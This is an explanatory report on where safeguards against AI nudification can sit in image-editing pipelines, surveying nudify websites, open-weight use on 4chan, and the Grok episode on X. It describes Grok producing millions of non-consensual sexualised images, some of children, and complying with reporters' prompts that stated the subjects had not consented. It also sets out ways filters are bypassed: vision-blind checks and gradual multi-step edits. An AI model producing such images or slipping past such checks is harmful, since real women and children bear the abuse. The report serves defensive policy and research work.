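# Where to put safeguards against nudification in AI image editing

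## How an AI image edit is made and where it can be stopped

AI image editors change a photograph in response to a written request, sometimes with a marked area to show where the change should go. People use them to repair old prints, remove strangers from holiday pictures or show a sofa in another fabric. The same programs can be used for nudification, which means turning an ordinary photo of a clothed person into a realistic nude or sexualised picture of that person. A sexual or nude image of a real person that someone makes or alters with AI without that person's consent is synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (synthetic NCII). If the person is a minor, the image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

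Companies, lawmakers and researchers have put safeguards at almost every stage between the upload of a photo and the spread of the edited result. What a safeguard can do depends heavily on its stage. A harmless edit can illustrate the stages. Suppose someone has a photo of a friend in a red coat and wants the coat to be green.

### From a red coat to a green one

The user uploads the photo and types a sentence asking for a green coat. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines the task as producing an edited image from a source image and a written instruction. It lists colour changes under "attribute modification", in the same table as adding, removing and replacing objects. OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation* shows a similar edit that recolours a striped vase in a kitchen photo and leaves the rest of the kitchen unchanged.

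The software then has to match the word "coat" to a specific area of the photo. *VIBE* (2026) describes an editor that passes the instruction and the photo together to a vision-language model (a model that processes text and images jointly), which produces a clearer signal for the part of the system that draws. Some services also rewrite the request. In OpenAI's conversational interface, a language model automatically revises the prompt, so the image model may receive a sentence the user never typed.

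Next, an encoder compresses the photo into a much smaller grid of numbers, its latent representation. The drawing happens there, by a process called diffusion. Zang and colleagues set out the mathematics for Stable Diffusion, a well-known open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters (its weights) anyone can download, run and alter. During training, the software mixes a clean latent $z_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

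$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The picture is nearly clean when $\alpha_t$ is close to 1 and nearly pure noise when $\alpha_t$ is close to 0. The network learns to predict the noise from the mixture, the step number and a condition such as the encoded text. To make a new picture, the software starts from noise and repeatedly subtracts a little of the noise the network predicts, until a picture is left.

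An editor adds the photo to that loop. In recent designs, according to *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026), the network works on three sets of numbers: $w$ for the words, $p$ for the source photo and $g$ for the target picture. At each moment $t$ the network, $v$, computes how the target should change:

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = v(g, p, w, t)$$

Only the target changes from step to step, while the text and the source photo stay fixed and guide each change. The text shifts the coat towards green, and the photo keeps the friend's face, the street and the folds of the cloth where they were. A decoder then expands the result into a full-size image. Some editors instead predict the picture piece by piece, basing each piece on the ones before it, and others combine the two methods. The stages before and after the drawing are much the same in all of them.

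Finally, the user gets the file, saves it, and perhaps posts it or sends it to someone. Once shared, it passes through messaging apps, social networks and search engines whose operators usually had no part in making it.

### Masks, instructions and the person in the photo

The user could also have painted over the coat and asked for something green in the painted area. This is inpainting, which regenerates a marked region of a photo, called the mask, and keeps the rest. *BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) defines it formally. Given a photo $x$, a mask $M$ and a text $y$, the model generates new content inside $M$ from $y$ and $(1-M)\odot x$, the part of the photo outside the mask.

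Instruction-based editing needs no mask, because the model works out which part of the image to change from the user's written instruction. In practice, mask-based and instruction-based editing overlap. OpenAI accepts a mask but treats it as guidance, and warns that the model may not follow its exact shape. A mask gives an operator looking for abuse an extra clue, since one that covers a person's torso narrows down what the user wants. Without a mask, the operator has only the instruction and the photo.

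Qiwei and colleagues describe nudification by inpainting, in which the model regenerates the body and leaves the face and surroundings unchanged. (Older "face-swap" fakes instead put a real face onto an existing pornographic picture.) The original photo doesn't show what is under the clothes, so the model makes up a body from patterns in its training data. But the face is real, and people who know the person will recognise it.

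An image editor starts from a photo, whereas a text-to-image generator starts from words alone. A generator can depict a private individual only if someone has first trained it on that person's appearance, but an editor needs just one photo. A filter that blocks celebrities' names therefore helps with generation but does nothing to stop someone editing a snapshot of a neighbour. The same model can often do both. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), for example, describes a system that edits when the user supplies a photo and otherwise skips the photo encoder and generates from text. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) counts the model's ability to transform input images among the new capabilities that "bring some new risks".

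Developers also work hard to keep people recognisable in edited images because customers want this, though abusers want it too. OpenAI has offered a setting for how much effort the model puts into matching the features of an uploaded picture, "especially facial features".

### Four places for a safeguard

A safeguard can sit at the input, in the model's weights, at the output or in distribution.

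A check at the input runs before the new picture exists. It can use the photo, the sentence, any mask and, if the operator keeps records, the account's history. This is enough for the coat request, since the photo shows a clothed adult and the sentence is about colour. Vaguer requests are harder to check because the check has to estimate what the model will draw.

Developers build safeguards into a model's weights before anyone requests an edit. *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), a statement from Black Forest Labs, the developer of the FLUX image models, describes two ways to do this: filtering nude and pornographic material out of the training data, and further training to suppress certain concepts in the finished model. At that stage, the developer knows roughly what the model can draw, but not who will request an edit or whose photo they will use.

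An output check can examine whether the finished picture shows a nude person, which an input check could only predict. An operator that still has the original photo and the instruction can also compare them with the result. If a person is clothed in the upload and nude in the result, that is about as clear a sign of nudification as the pipeline produces.

Most of that information is gone by the time the picture circulates. A social network receives a file, a caption, an account name and perhaps a watermark, but normally not the original photo or the instruction. Distribution also includes spreading the tools. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sorts the technologies behind synthetic NCII into eleven categories, and only three (training datasets, models and the interfaces people use) are for making the images. The other eight spread the images or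 help people find, host, advertise and pay for the images and the tools.

Consent cannot be detected at any of the four places, because neither the image nor the prompt records whether the person pictured agreed to the edit. A woman retouching her own nude portrait and a stranger altering a stolen copy can upload the same file and type the same prompt. An operator can require users to tick a box confirming consent, but users who lack consent have a strong reason to lie. The person pictured knows whether they agreed, but normally has no part in the process until the image is already circulating and someone tells them about it.

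Every earlier safeguard relies on a proxy for consent, such as nudity in the edited image or clothing that was in the original and is now missing. No proxy is needed for minors because, as Ding and colleagues note, children cannot consent. But someone then has to judge age from a photo, which introduces other errors.

### Who controls each place

Where an edit can be stopped depends mostly on where the model runs. A hosted service runs on its operator's computers, so the operator can check every request and result. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the order of checks at one such service. A language model screens the request and can refuse it before it reaches the image model. A second model, trained to reason about content policies, then examines the text and any uploaded images, and can stop generation. It also checks the finished image before the user receives it. Images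 that pass carry an invisible watermark and metadata about their origin. All the checks run on OpenAI's machines, where users can't tamper with them.

Many apps have no model of their own. They send the user's photo and written request to another firm's model through an API (a connection between programs) and show the result. The model firm keeps control of the weights and its own filters but gives app developers some choice over how strict the filters are. OpenAI offers developers a standard setting and a less restrictive one. Black Forest Labs' help page *Why is my prompt getting moderated?* describes a scale from 0, the strictest, to 5, with 2 as the default. Both firms also tell the developer whether an edit was blocked before or after the image was generated.

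The model company may be unable to tell an app's users apart. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that apps attach a coded identifier for each user to requests. Without one, a user's twentieth attempt to undress a classmate can look like any other request from a busy app.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs every step of the edit themselves. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that once a developer releases a model this way, others can modify it and run it without oversight, in some cases on consumer hardware, and nobody can withdraw every copy if a weakness turns up later. Users can also attach a LoRA, a small add-on file that adapts the model to a person, a style or a kind of content. The company supplies filters with its open-weight models, and the licences for its most capable ones require their use. That requirement probably works on businesses, which have reputations and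 money to lose, but it seems unlikely to stop an anonymous user at home.

| Place | Hosted service | App calling another firm's model | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Operator | Model firm, within limits the app developer can adjust; the app can add its own checks | User |
| Weights | Operator | Model firm | Developer until release, then the user |
| Output | Operator | Model firm, within limits the app developer can adjust; the app can add its own checks | User |
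| Distribution | Operator can mark files and close accounts; then platforms | Model firm can mark files; app can close accounts; then app stores and platforms | Platforms, web hosts and search engines |

The table shows who can act, but those who can act don't always do so. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, tested this with 5,940 pairs of an image and an instruction, covering eleven kinds of risk, including sexual content. They sent the pairs to Alibaba's hosted Qwen editor and also ran its underlying open-weight model on their own machines. The local copy blocked nothing. Alibaba could block requests to its hosted editor, but it blocked only 7.2% of those with a harmful aim, compared with 87.1% for Google's Gemini and 81.6% for OpenAI's GPT Image. In a more extreme case, a nudification business can download an open-weight model and sell access to it as a hosted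 service, so the operator who controls every check is also the one selling the abuse.

These figures are limited because the researchers counted decisions to allow or refuse an edit and did not grade the pictures. A model that can no longer draw nudity may return an image every time, with the person still dressed, and the researchers would count each one as allowed.

### Four questions for every safeguard

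What does it catch? Who can remove it? How does it fail? What lawful editing does it block?

The table provides most of the answer to the question about removal. The other questions are essentially about two kinds of error. A false negative is an abusive edit that a safeguard lets through, and a false positive is a lawful edit that it blocks.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports how many violations its safeguards missed. The company generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its rules on sex, violence and other subjects, and an automated grader judged 685 to be violations. The check on prompts caught 529 of these and the check on images caught 598. Together they caught 658, or 96.1%, and missed 27. If the two checks had failed independently, they would have missed about 20. Cases that get past one check are therefore somewhat more likely than average to get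 past the other, so adding checks helps less than multiplying their error rates would suggest.

The same document shows that one layer's catch rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many violations the other layers left for it. In a slower "thinking" mode, the two checks missed 12.5% of the violating images, about three times the share they missed in the ordinary mode. But in the thinking mode the model itself turned many bad requests into harmless pictures, so there were far fewer violations to catch. As a share of all images generated, undetected violations were 0.87% in the ordinary mode and 0.84% in the thinking mode.

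False positive rates vary just as much with the test. Yang and colleagues found that Gemini blocked 14.0% of benign requests, including requests to blur or hide disturbing content, but 3.6% on a separate set of everyday photos. Google and OpenAI have both released newer models since, so the exact numbers have probably changed, but the reason for the gap probably hasn't. Many of the harmless pictures in the main test had themes close to the forbidden ones, and those are the hardest for a filter to judge correctly.

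Most checks rely on a classifier, a model that sorts prompts or images into categories such as allowed and blocked. The operator chooses how suspicious a case must be before the system blocks it, and a stricter setting blocks more abusive edits but also more lawful ones. Because lawful edits on a general-purpose editor presumably far outnumber abusive ones, even a small error rate can block many of them. Suppose, for illustration, that an editor receives a million requests, 1,000 of them abusive, and its classifier catches 96% of the abusive requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would stop 960 abusive edits and 9,990 lawful ones. Whether that tradeoff is acceptable depends on what the lawful edits were. Keeping someone from being undressed by a stranger justifies making a shopper spend a few seconds asking again for a green coat. The harm is greater for a surgeon or a life-drawing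 teacher whose work is refused every time, because they can't use the editor for that work at all.

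## How nudified images are made in practice

There are roughly three ways to get a nudified picture of a classmate or colleague. Some websites exist to sell them. Open-weight models can make them on a home computer, and people who know how to run these models often take requests from people who don't. General-purpose hosted services also sometimes make them when a user asks. The best-documented case is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, whose account on the social network X posted millions of sexualised images around New Year 2026.

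Researchers have studied all three routes, but they counted website visitors for one, files on a message board for another and posts on X for the third. Because these measures differ, the routes are very hard to compare, even though each is fairly easy to describe.

### Websites that sell nudification

Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) examined 20 nudification websites in July 2024 for *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*. They found the sites through campaign groups' lists and "top ten"-style articles, and stopped when further articles turned up no new sites. One researcher went through every site as a customer would, and a second independently went through half of them as a check. They didn't upload any photos, because the businesses might abuse a real person's picture. The results therefore describe what the sites advertise, which some may not deliver.

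Eighteen of the 20 services advertised automatic undressing from an uploaded photo. Of the other two, one had people do the work with AI tools and the other swapped faces onto other bodies. Nine also offered to show the person in a sexual act, and five offered to change the person's clothes to something like lingerie or a bikini. Nineteen specialised in images of women.

Ten of the 20 sites said in their terms of service that customers needed the consent of the person in the photo, and seven of them also mentioned this where a customer would see it. *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the same work, reports that none of the 20 checked whether customers had that consent. Seven sites required the person in the photo to be an adult, but stated this only in their terms of service. Some sellers advertise the lack of consent, according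 to Tech Policy Press' *New study examines features and policies for 29 AI undressing apps*.

The nudification websites charged an average of $0.64 per image, and the lowest price was $0.06. On a deepfake forum that has since closed, people charged an average of $87.50 to make a video. A video takes more work than a single image, so this comparison overstates the fall in price. The websites' customers also need no skill or special hardware, and four of the sites didn't require them to log in.

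The widest count of nudify sites comes from *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies online abuse and extremism. In March 2026, ISD found 181 sites where a visitor could upload a photo of a real person and get back a sexualised picture or video. The sites drew an average of 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, and the busiest drew more than 9 million. Of the 163 sites accessible from the UK, two verified that the visitor was an adult.

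The forty million figure counts visitors to these sites, not people who nudified someone. A person who visits three sites presumably counts three times, and many visitors may leave without making an image. ISD also included face-swapping, clothes-changing and general editing tools that lacked safeguards, so some visitors may have come for something harmless. But ISD could only count sites it found through ordinary web searches, and it thinks the true number is much larger.

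The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) believes the market has grown since 2023, when the research firm Graphika counted 34 providers with 24 million unique visitors in a month. That seems likely, but ISD found more than five times as many sites as Graphika with less than twice the traffic, so some of the increase may just come from a more thorough search. An earlier ISD count, in *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, found 31 sites with 20.7 million visits in May 2025. It doesn't show whether the market has grown, because it measures visits rather than unique visitors, and one visitor can make many visits.

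ISD reports that these businesses typically run general-purpose open-weight models, such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX, behind a simple upload page.

### Open-weight models and the people who run them

The same models are available to anyone with a good enough graphics card. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied what people do with them on a board of the anonymous forum 4chan where users ask each other for sexual images. They collected 3,661 threads containing 49,874 images and videos from 27 January to 8 March 2026.

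The researchers filtered that material for sexually explicit images, then used a commercial detector to find the ones AI had generated. Such detectors tend to miss photos in which AI has replaced only the clothes, because most of the picture is still a real photograph, so the researchers trained another detector to find those. They checked 200 videos, found that more than 98% were AI-generated sexual content, and therefore counted every video as synthetic NCII.

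The final set contained 24,105 items: 13,539 wholly generated images, 8,203 videos and 2,363 photos in which only the clothes had been removed or replaced. Such edited photos, which are probably what most people imagine when they hear "nudification", made up about a tenth of the material. The detector for them was trained on only 206 images, so that count is less reliable than the others. A safeguard that checks only for clothes being removed from an otherwise unchanged photo would miss most of what this board's users posted.

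About 55.8% of the items showed people who weren't celebrities, and the researchers counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity. Earlier research found 4.7%, and the researchers conclude that abusers have shifted towards people they know. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because earlier studies covered places such as a marketplace that allowed only celebrities as targets. The requests are better evidence. Of the 16,876 on the board, 74.8% were for people who weren't celebrities. An automated classifier made the distinction and was right on 88 of 100 test images.

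A typical requester posts an ordinary photo of a clothed person and describes the image they want. Using face recognition, Cui and colleagues found a matching sexual image in the same thread for 22.6% of requests. The real success rate is probably higher, since the software can miss an unclear face and some providers offer to continue in private chats, where they usually charge. The rate was slightly higher for celebrities (25.2%) than for non-celebrities (21.7%), but most responses were still to requests for non-celebrities because there were so many more of them.

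Most people on the board, then, rely on someone else to run an open-weight model for them. The researchers identified 61 named accounts that had each posted at least five items. Together they posted 4,981 items, about a fifth of the total, and one account posted 780. Seventeen of the 61 also taught others how to make the images. Some providers demanded the target's name and her relationship to the requester before they would help, which ties the image to a real identity and makes it far more useful for harassment.

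The commercial detector attributed 42.4% of the wholly generated images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3% to FLUX. It attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open-weight video model. Shared add-on models seem to matter more for celebrities, who have been photographed enough to train one, whereas a single photo is enough to undress a private person or animate them in a video. The study doesn't identify which models made the 2,363 undressed photos, which fit the narrowest definition of nudification, because the detector can't reliably trace a picture that is mostly real.

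### Grok on X

Grok has a public account on X, which has the same owner as xAI. Anyone can tag Grok in a reply to a post with a request, and Grok answers in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain that this changed the nature of the abuse because abusers previously had to find a tool, obtain a photo, generate the image in private and post it somewhere, whereas on X they could do all of this with one public reply to a photo a woman had posted.

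According to The Independent, X gave users a feature for altering real photos on 29 December 2025. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after.

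Copyleaks, a company that detects AI content, made an early estimate of how many of these images were sexualised. It found about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December in the stream of images it was watching, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on 5 January, used a larger sample. On 22 January the Times published its own estimate and one from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. Both work out at well over a hundred sexualised images a minute.

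| | AI Forensics | Conger and colleagues | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | More than 20,000 | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January |
| What they counted | People in minimal clothing | Sexualised images of women | Men, women or children in sexual positions, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual |
| Share of images | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
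| Estimated total | None given | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | Just over 3 million of 4.6 million |

The Times's estimate of 1.8 million and CCDH's of 3 million differ mainly because the two groups counted different things. CCDH included men and children and treated swimwear as sexual, while the Times counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure. CCDH's period was also two days longer. Sampling error explains little of the gap, since it is under one percentage point for a random sample of 20,000. Both groups used AI models to sort the pictures, and the Times checked a selection by hand.

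As Conger and colleagues describe the methods, neither group tested whether the person was real or had agreed to the picture, so both totals will include some images that are not synthetic NCII because they show invented people or users who asked for pictures of themselves. Given how many requests were replies to other people's photos, excluding those images probably wouldn't change the order of magnitude.

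The estimate for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and any mistakes in judging age from a picture would add to the uncertainty. AI Forensics found that 2% of its images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but that figure includes images that were not sexualised.

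As its first restriction, X limited image generation to paying users on 9 January 2026 (8 January, according to The Times). The number of images fell a lot, but a paywall only reduces the number of people who can make requests. It doesn't distinguish a request for a green coat from a request for a transparent one. Fontana and colleagues cite an independent audit which argued that X had found a way to make money from the feature without dealing with the risk.

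On 14 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". DW notes that the block also applied to paying users. Grok would also stop generating such pictures from scratch in places where they are illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. The next day, The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that the editing block wasn't yet working.

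Even when Grok's restrictions worked, they left gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions also didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could keep generating sexual content in private.

*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, 2026) describes how nine reporters then tested Grok. They told it that the people in the photos hadn't consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, and five days later for 29 of 43, according to a summary by the security company Malwarebytes. In 31 of the 45 cases in the first round, the reporters had said that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated by the pictures. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts.

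Reporters wrote these prompts to test the limits, so 45 out of 55 doesn't measure how often an ordinary abusive user would succeed. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, a fuller text of the article, also reports that Grok's public account was no longer producing the same flood of such images. Still, three competitors refused these requests, so refusing them doesn't require a new kind of safeguard.

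In June 2026, WIRED magazine found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok's website, including some of an American politician, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). A block on editing can prevent new images but does not remove those already online. In November, Virginia and Oregon sued over the images, as Barmann reports in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (2026).

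### What people asked for after the block

Fontana and colleagues studied Grok's public account from 19 February to 27 March 2026, after the block. They collected about two million conversations by retrieving the account's latest replies at random times. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of these conversations, and the images from 50,041 were still available.

A vision-language model then classified each conversation by whether the user explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and whether Grok complied. It flagged 2,643 conversations as meeting both criteria. One human annotator reviewed all of those and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with images. In 57 of them, the user claimed to be the person in the photo.

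The annotator judged 1,117 of the model's flags (42%) to be wrong, even though the model had the request, the original photo (when there was one) and the result, which is about as much information as any safeguard could have. The researchers wanted the model to be over-sensitive, since a person would check its work. Three of them also labelled a test set of 200 conversations and mostly agreed. Where they disagreed, it was sometimes unclear whether a picture was intimate or showed a real person. An automatic filter has to make the same judgements without a person checking them.

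To find out what users had asked for, the researchers ran written summaries of the 1,526 conversations through LLooM, a tool that uses language models to group texts by theme. LLooM generated 12 themes, and the researchers dropped one as too broad. The tool then scored every conversation against the other 11, and three quarters matched at least two. By its scoring, 60.4% of the conversations involved making clothes more revealing, 54.1% involved changing the person's clothes to a sexualised outfit, and 42.2% involved removing clothes or increasing nudity. Smaller shares involved changing the pose (20.2%) or making the fabric sheer or otherwise different (14.7%).

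The 54.1% is a share of confirmed cases in which Grok complied. Refused requests never entered the sample, so it isn't a share of all requests to Grok, or even of all abusive ones. Leaving them out may explain why so many of the sampled requests name an outfit or a material and never mention nudity. Only 5.2% asked for swimwear, the example X had used when it announced the block. The block may have caused that low share, but there is no comparable sample from before 14 January to check.

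The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, but 170 repeat users accounted for 56.2% of the cases, and the nine most active users accounted for a fifth.

ISD counted posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance, whether or not Grok complied. It found more than 428,000 between 1 November 2025 and 1 April 2026, most of them from the end of December to 11 January. There were still over 33,000 in February and over 15,000 in March.

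ISD says that Grok "appears to have stopped producing the requested content", but Fontana and colleagues confirmed new cases throughout their five weeks. Fontana and colleagues have better evidence on this point because they compared the pictures Grok received with the ones it posted, while ISD's figures come from searching for the requests. Both could be partly right if Grok refused most requests and complied with some. Dividing the confirmed images by ISD's requests wouldn't give a success rate, because the two groups searched for different things and nobody outside X knows what fraction of Grok's conversations the sample captured.

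The public flood clearly subsided, but CCDH's 65% in early January and the 3% Fontana and colleagues found in February and March don't establish a 95% reduction, because the two studies counted different things. CCDH counted any picture of someone in swimwear, while Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request to sexualise a real person. Fontana and colleagues say they can't tell whether the rate rose or fell.

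### Harm to the people in the pictures

Conger and colleagues quote a post from 5 January in which one woman wrote to Grok, "I didn't give you my permission." She also told it to delete the picture, which was already public by then.

Most of the detailed research on victims covers image-based sexual abuse in general, including the sharing of real photos. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 people in which the harm went well beyond immediate distress to include isolation, a break with their former social lives and a sense of threat to their existence. It's reasonable to expect similar harm from convincing fakes, though how similar is less certain. Gibson and colleagues add that abusers can use the pictures to extort and harass victims.

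ISD read requests and discussions on more than 30 platforms, and its examples show how nudification happens among people who know each other. One user wanted pictures of a teacher so that she would lose her job. Another planned to "leak" a fake nude into a woman's group chat while she was mentally unstable. Such pictures can humiliate a woman even if her employer or the people in her group chat don't believe they are genuine, yet some users argued that nudification can't be illegal because the naked version of the picture doesn't really exist. On X, abusers often seemed to want the woman herself to see the picture.

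In the sample of Grok conversations, 80.9% of the people targeted appeared to be women. The researchers' model classed 22.7% as private individuals, but it assigned people's public roles correctly only 52% of the time, so that share is a rough guess.

Children are victims on all three routes. CCDH's sample included children, and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, reported that people had used Grok's separate app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator. In a Save the Children survey of young people in Spain, one in five said they had been the target of a deepfake nude while a minor, according to an Indicator article that beSpacific reposted as *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*. The figure is self-reported, and some respondents may have meant a threat or a rumour. Even if the true rate is a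 quarter of that, about one child in every classroom has been a target.

### Which safeguards could reach which route

xAI runs Grok as a hosted service, so it could have stopped most of the Grok images by checking requests and finished pictures. The operators of nudification websites could run the same checks, but they would be refusing their own customers. When people run a model on a home computer, nobody else can check what they request or make. If a nudification website secretly sent photos to a mainstream company's model through an API, that company's checks would apply, but ISD's account of how these sites work suggests that most do not do this.

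Safeguards in a model's weights could have a wider reach, because the websites and the providers on 4chan depend on the same few families of open-weight models. Releasing a model that can't draw convincing nudity creates extra work for both, but doesn't affect the copies of Stable Diffusion that people already have.

Safeguards on distribution affect each route differently. Nudification websites need to attract and charge customers, so they depend on search engines, app stores, advertising and payment firms. The providers on 4chan give most of their work away, so cutting off payments would barely affect them. They depend on the board, somewhere to download models and somewhere to host files. X, which both made the images and published them, could have checked each one before posting it. It could also have suspended the nine accounts behind a fifth of the confirmed cases.

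Nobody appears to have measured how much nudification happens on each route, which would help in deciding where to put the most effort. Conger and colleagues note that Grok's output in a few days exceeded the collections on other sites, including a forum that hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak. But this compares the number of images Grok generated with the number of videos other sites displayed publicly, and most customers of nudification websites never display what they make. Cui and colleagues say they can't see what these websites or private groups produce, and ISD has the same problem with encrypted chats.

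The routes also overlap. Users on 4chan post links to nudification websites, and Ding and colleagues describe Telegram groups whose members made their images with Grok. A proper estimate would probably have to start with a sample of victims and trace each picture to the tool that made it. Current detectors can't reliably identify the tool when only the clothes in a photo have changed.

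## Checks on the request and the uploaded photo

A hosted service can first stop a nudified picture when the request arrives. Software has to decide nearly every case, using some mix of the checks below, because there are too many requests for people to review. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), users of its tools make 4 billion images a week. Reviewing them all at five seconds each would take about 139,000 people working full time.

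| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter | The typed request | A block if a listed word appears | Abusive requests in ordinary words |
| Text classifier | The typed request | A score for each kind of forbidden content | Requests whose meaning depends on the photo |
| Joint check | The photo and the request, sometimes with earlier messages | Allow or refuse | Lawful and abusive edits that look alike |
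| Real-person and age detection | The photo | A label such as "adult" or "child" | Young-looking adults and older teenagers |
| Matching with known abuse images | A fingerprint of the photo | Match or no match | Any photo that isn't on a list yet |
| CSAM classifier | The photo | A score, often for a human reviewer | Innocent photos that the edit would sexualise |

### What the words reveal

A word filter is cheap, instant and easy to understand, but it can block harmless requests, such as one for nude-coloured shoes or a leaflet about breast cancer. It also misses any request that names an outfit or a fabric instead of nudity, as many of the requests Grok fulfilled did.

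More advanced systems may still rely on single words. Yang and colleagues wrote nine general instructions and applied each one unchanged to 660 images. A text classifier gave two of the abusive instructions identical scores, but OpenAI's GPT Image refused one every time and allowed the other in a third of cases. The researchers suspect that a trigger word, "inappropriate", caused the difference. Two instructions are weak evidence, but a system that responded to the meaning of both sentences would probably have treated them more similarly.

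A text classifier analyzes the whole sentence. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the company's free classifier for developers, which accepts text and images and returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories. On text, it scored 0.950 out of 1 for sexual content and 0.872 for sexual content involving minors, on a measure that combines how much bad content a classifier catches with how often its flags are right.

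Those scores are good, but the categories are a poor fit for nudification. The "sexual" category covers content intended to arouse, and none of the 13 categories covers undressing someone without consent. The category for sexual content involving minors works only on text, so an app developer who relied on it would have no check for a child in the uploaded photo.

The main problem with checking only the text is that identical requests get the same score, whatever photo comes with them, and better training can't fix this. Suppose a swimwear shop has photographed a hired model in a bathrobe and asks for an edit showing her in this season's swimsuit. Someone else uploads a photo of a colleague at a barbecue and types the same sentence. A text classifier will either block the shop or help the colleague's abuser.

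### Reading the photo and the words together

A joint check gives the photo and the request to a model that can interpret them together. OpenAI lists "combined analysis of input images and prompts" among the safeguards for Images 2.5. In the swimwear example, such a check could detect the studio lighting in one photo and the paper plates in the other. These clues make a correct decision more likely but don't guarantee it, because an abuser can use a professional portrait and a small shop may photograph its stock in the garden.

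AI image editors don't seem to combine evidence from the instruction and the photo very well. In Yang and colleagues' test, the photo made almost no difference when the instruction was abusive. Gemini allowed 13.1% of abusive instructions with a harmless photo and 12.7% with an unsafe one, while GPT Image allowed 18.5% and 18.3%. When the instruction was neutral, such as improving the picture's quality, Gemini blocked only 24.2% of the unsafe photos and GPT Image blocked 22.4%.

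The researchers call this pattern "text-aware, vision-blind". It matters less for nudification than it sounds, because the uploaded photo is normally harmless. The more relevant numbers are the 13.1% and 18.5% of abusive instructions that got through with a harmless photo. They are only a rough guide, since they cover eleven kinds of risk and the instructions were general enough to fit any picture.

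The photo mattered most in the sexual content category, where Gemini allowed 65.2% of all requests involving safe photos and 24.4% of those involving unsafe ones. So it does react to nudity already in the upload, which could stop someone altering a stolen nude but doesn't protect a person who is fully dressed in the photo. It can also block legitimate requests. Across all categories, both systems blocked about a fifth of requests to hide or anonymise something in an unsafe picture, which is what a victim would ask for when censoring an image before showing it to a teacher or the police.

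### One message or the whole conversation

There are good reasons to check more than the latest message. A user can remove clothing a little at a time, so that each edit looks mild next to the one before, and a check needs the original upload to measure the total change. Users may also reveal that the person in the photo hasn't consented. Reuters' reporters told Grok this outright about their subjects, and such a statement is the best evidence about consent that an operator is likely to get.

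Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested in *UniSAFE* whether step-by-step editing gets past safeguards more often than a single edit. For each of 781 descriptions of harmful pictures, they wrote a single edit, in which the photo and the instruction each looked harmless alone, and a series of instructions that led to the same picture. Three AI models graded the results, and their scores agreed closely with human annotators' scores.

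With GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, the series of edits produced a harmful picture only slightly more often than the single edit. The rate rose from 29.0% to 31.3% for GPT-5 and from 51.6% to 53.9% for Gemini 2.5. With 781 cases, gaps of two points could easily be due to chance. For OmniGen2, an open-weight model, the rate fell from 44.9% to 17.4%, perhaps because a weaker model is worse at following a task over several steps.

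This test mixed many kinds of harm, and its series started from a generated picture instead of an uploaded photo, so the result might be different for a snapshot of a real person. Still, a harmless-looking photo and sentence got a harmful picture from Gemini 2.5 about half the time in one attempt, which suggests that gradual editing isn't the main gap.

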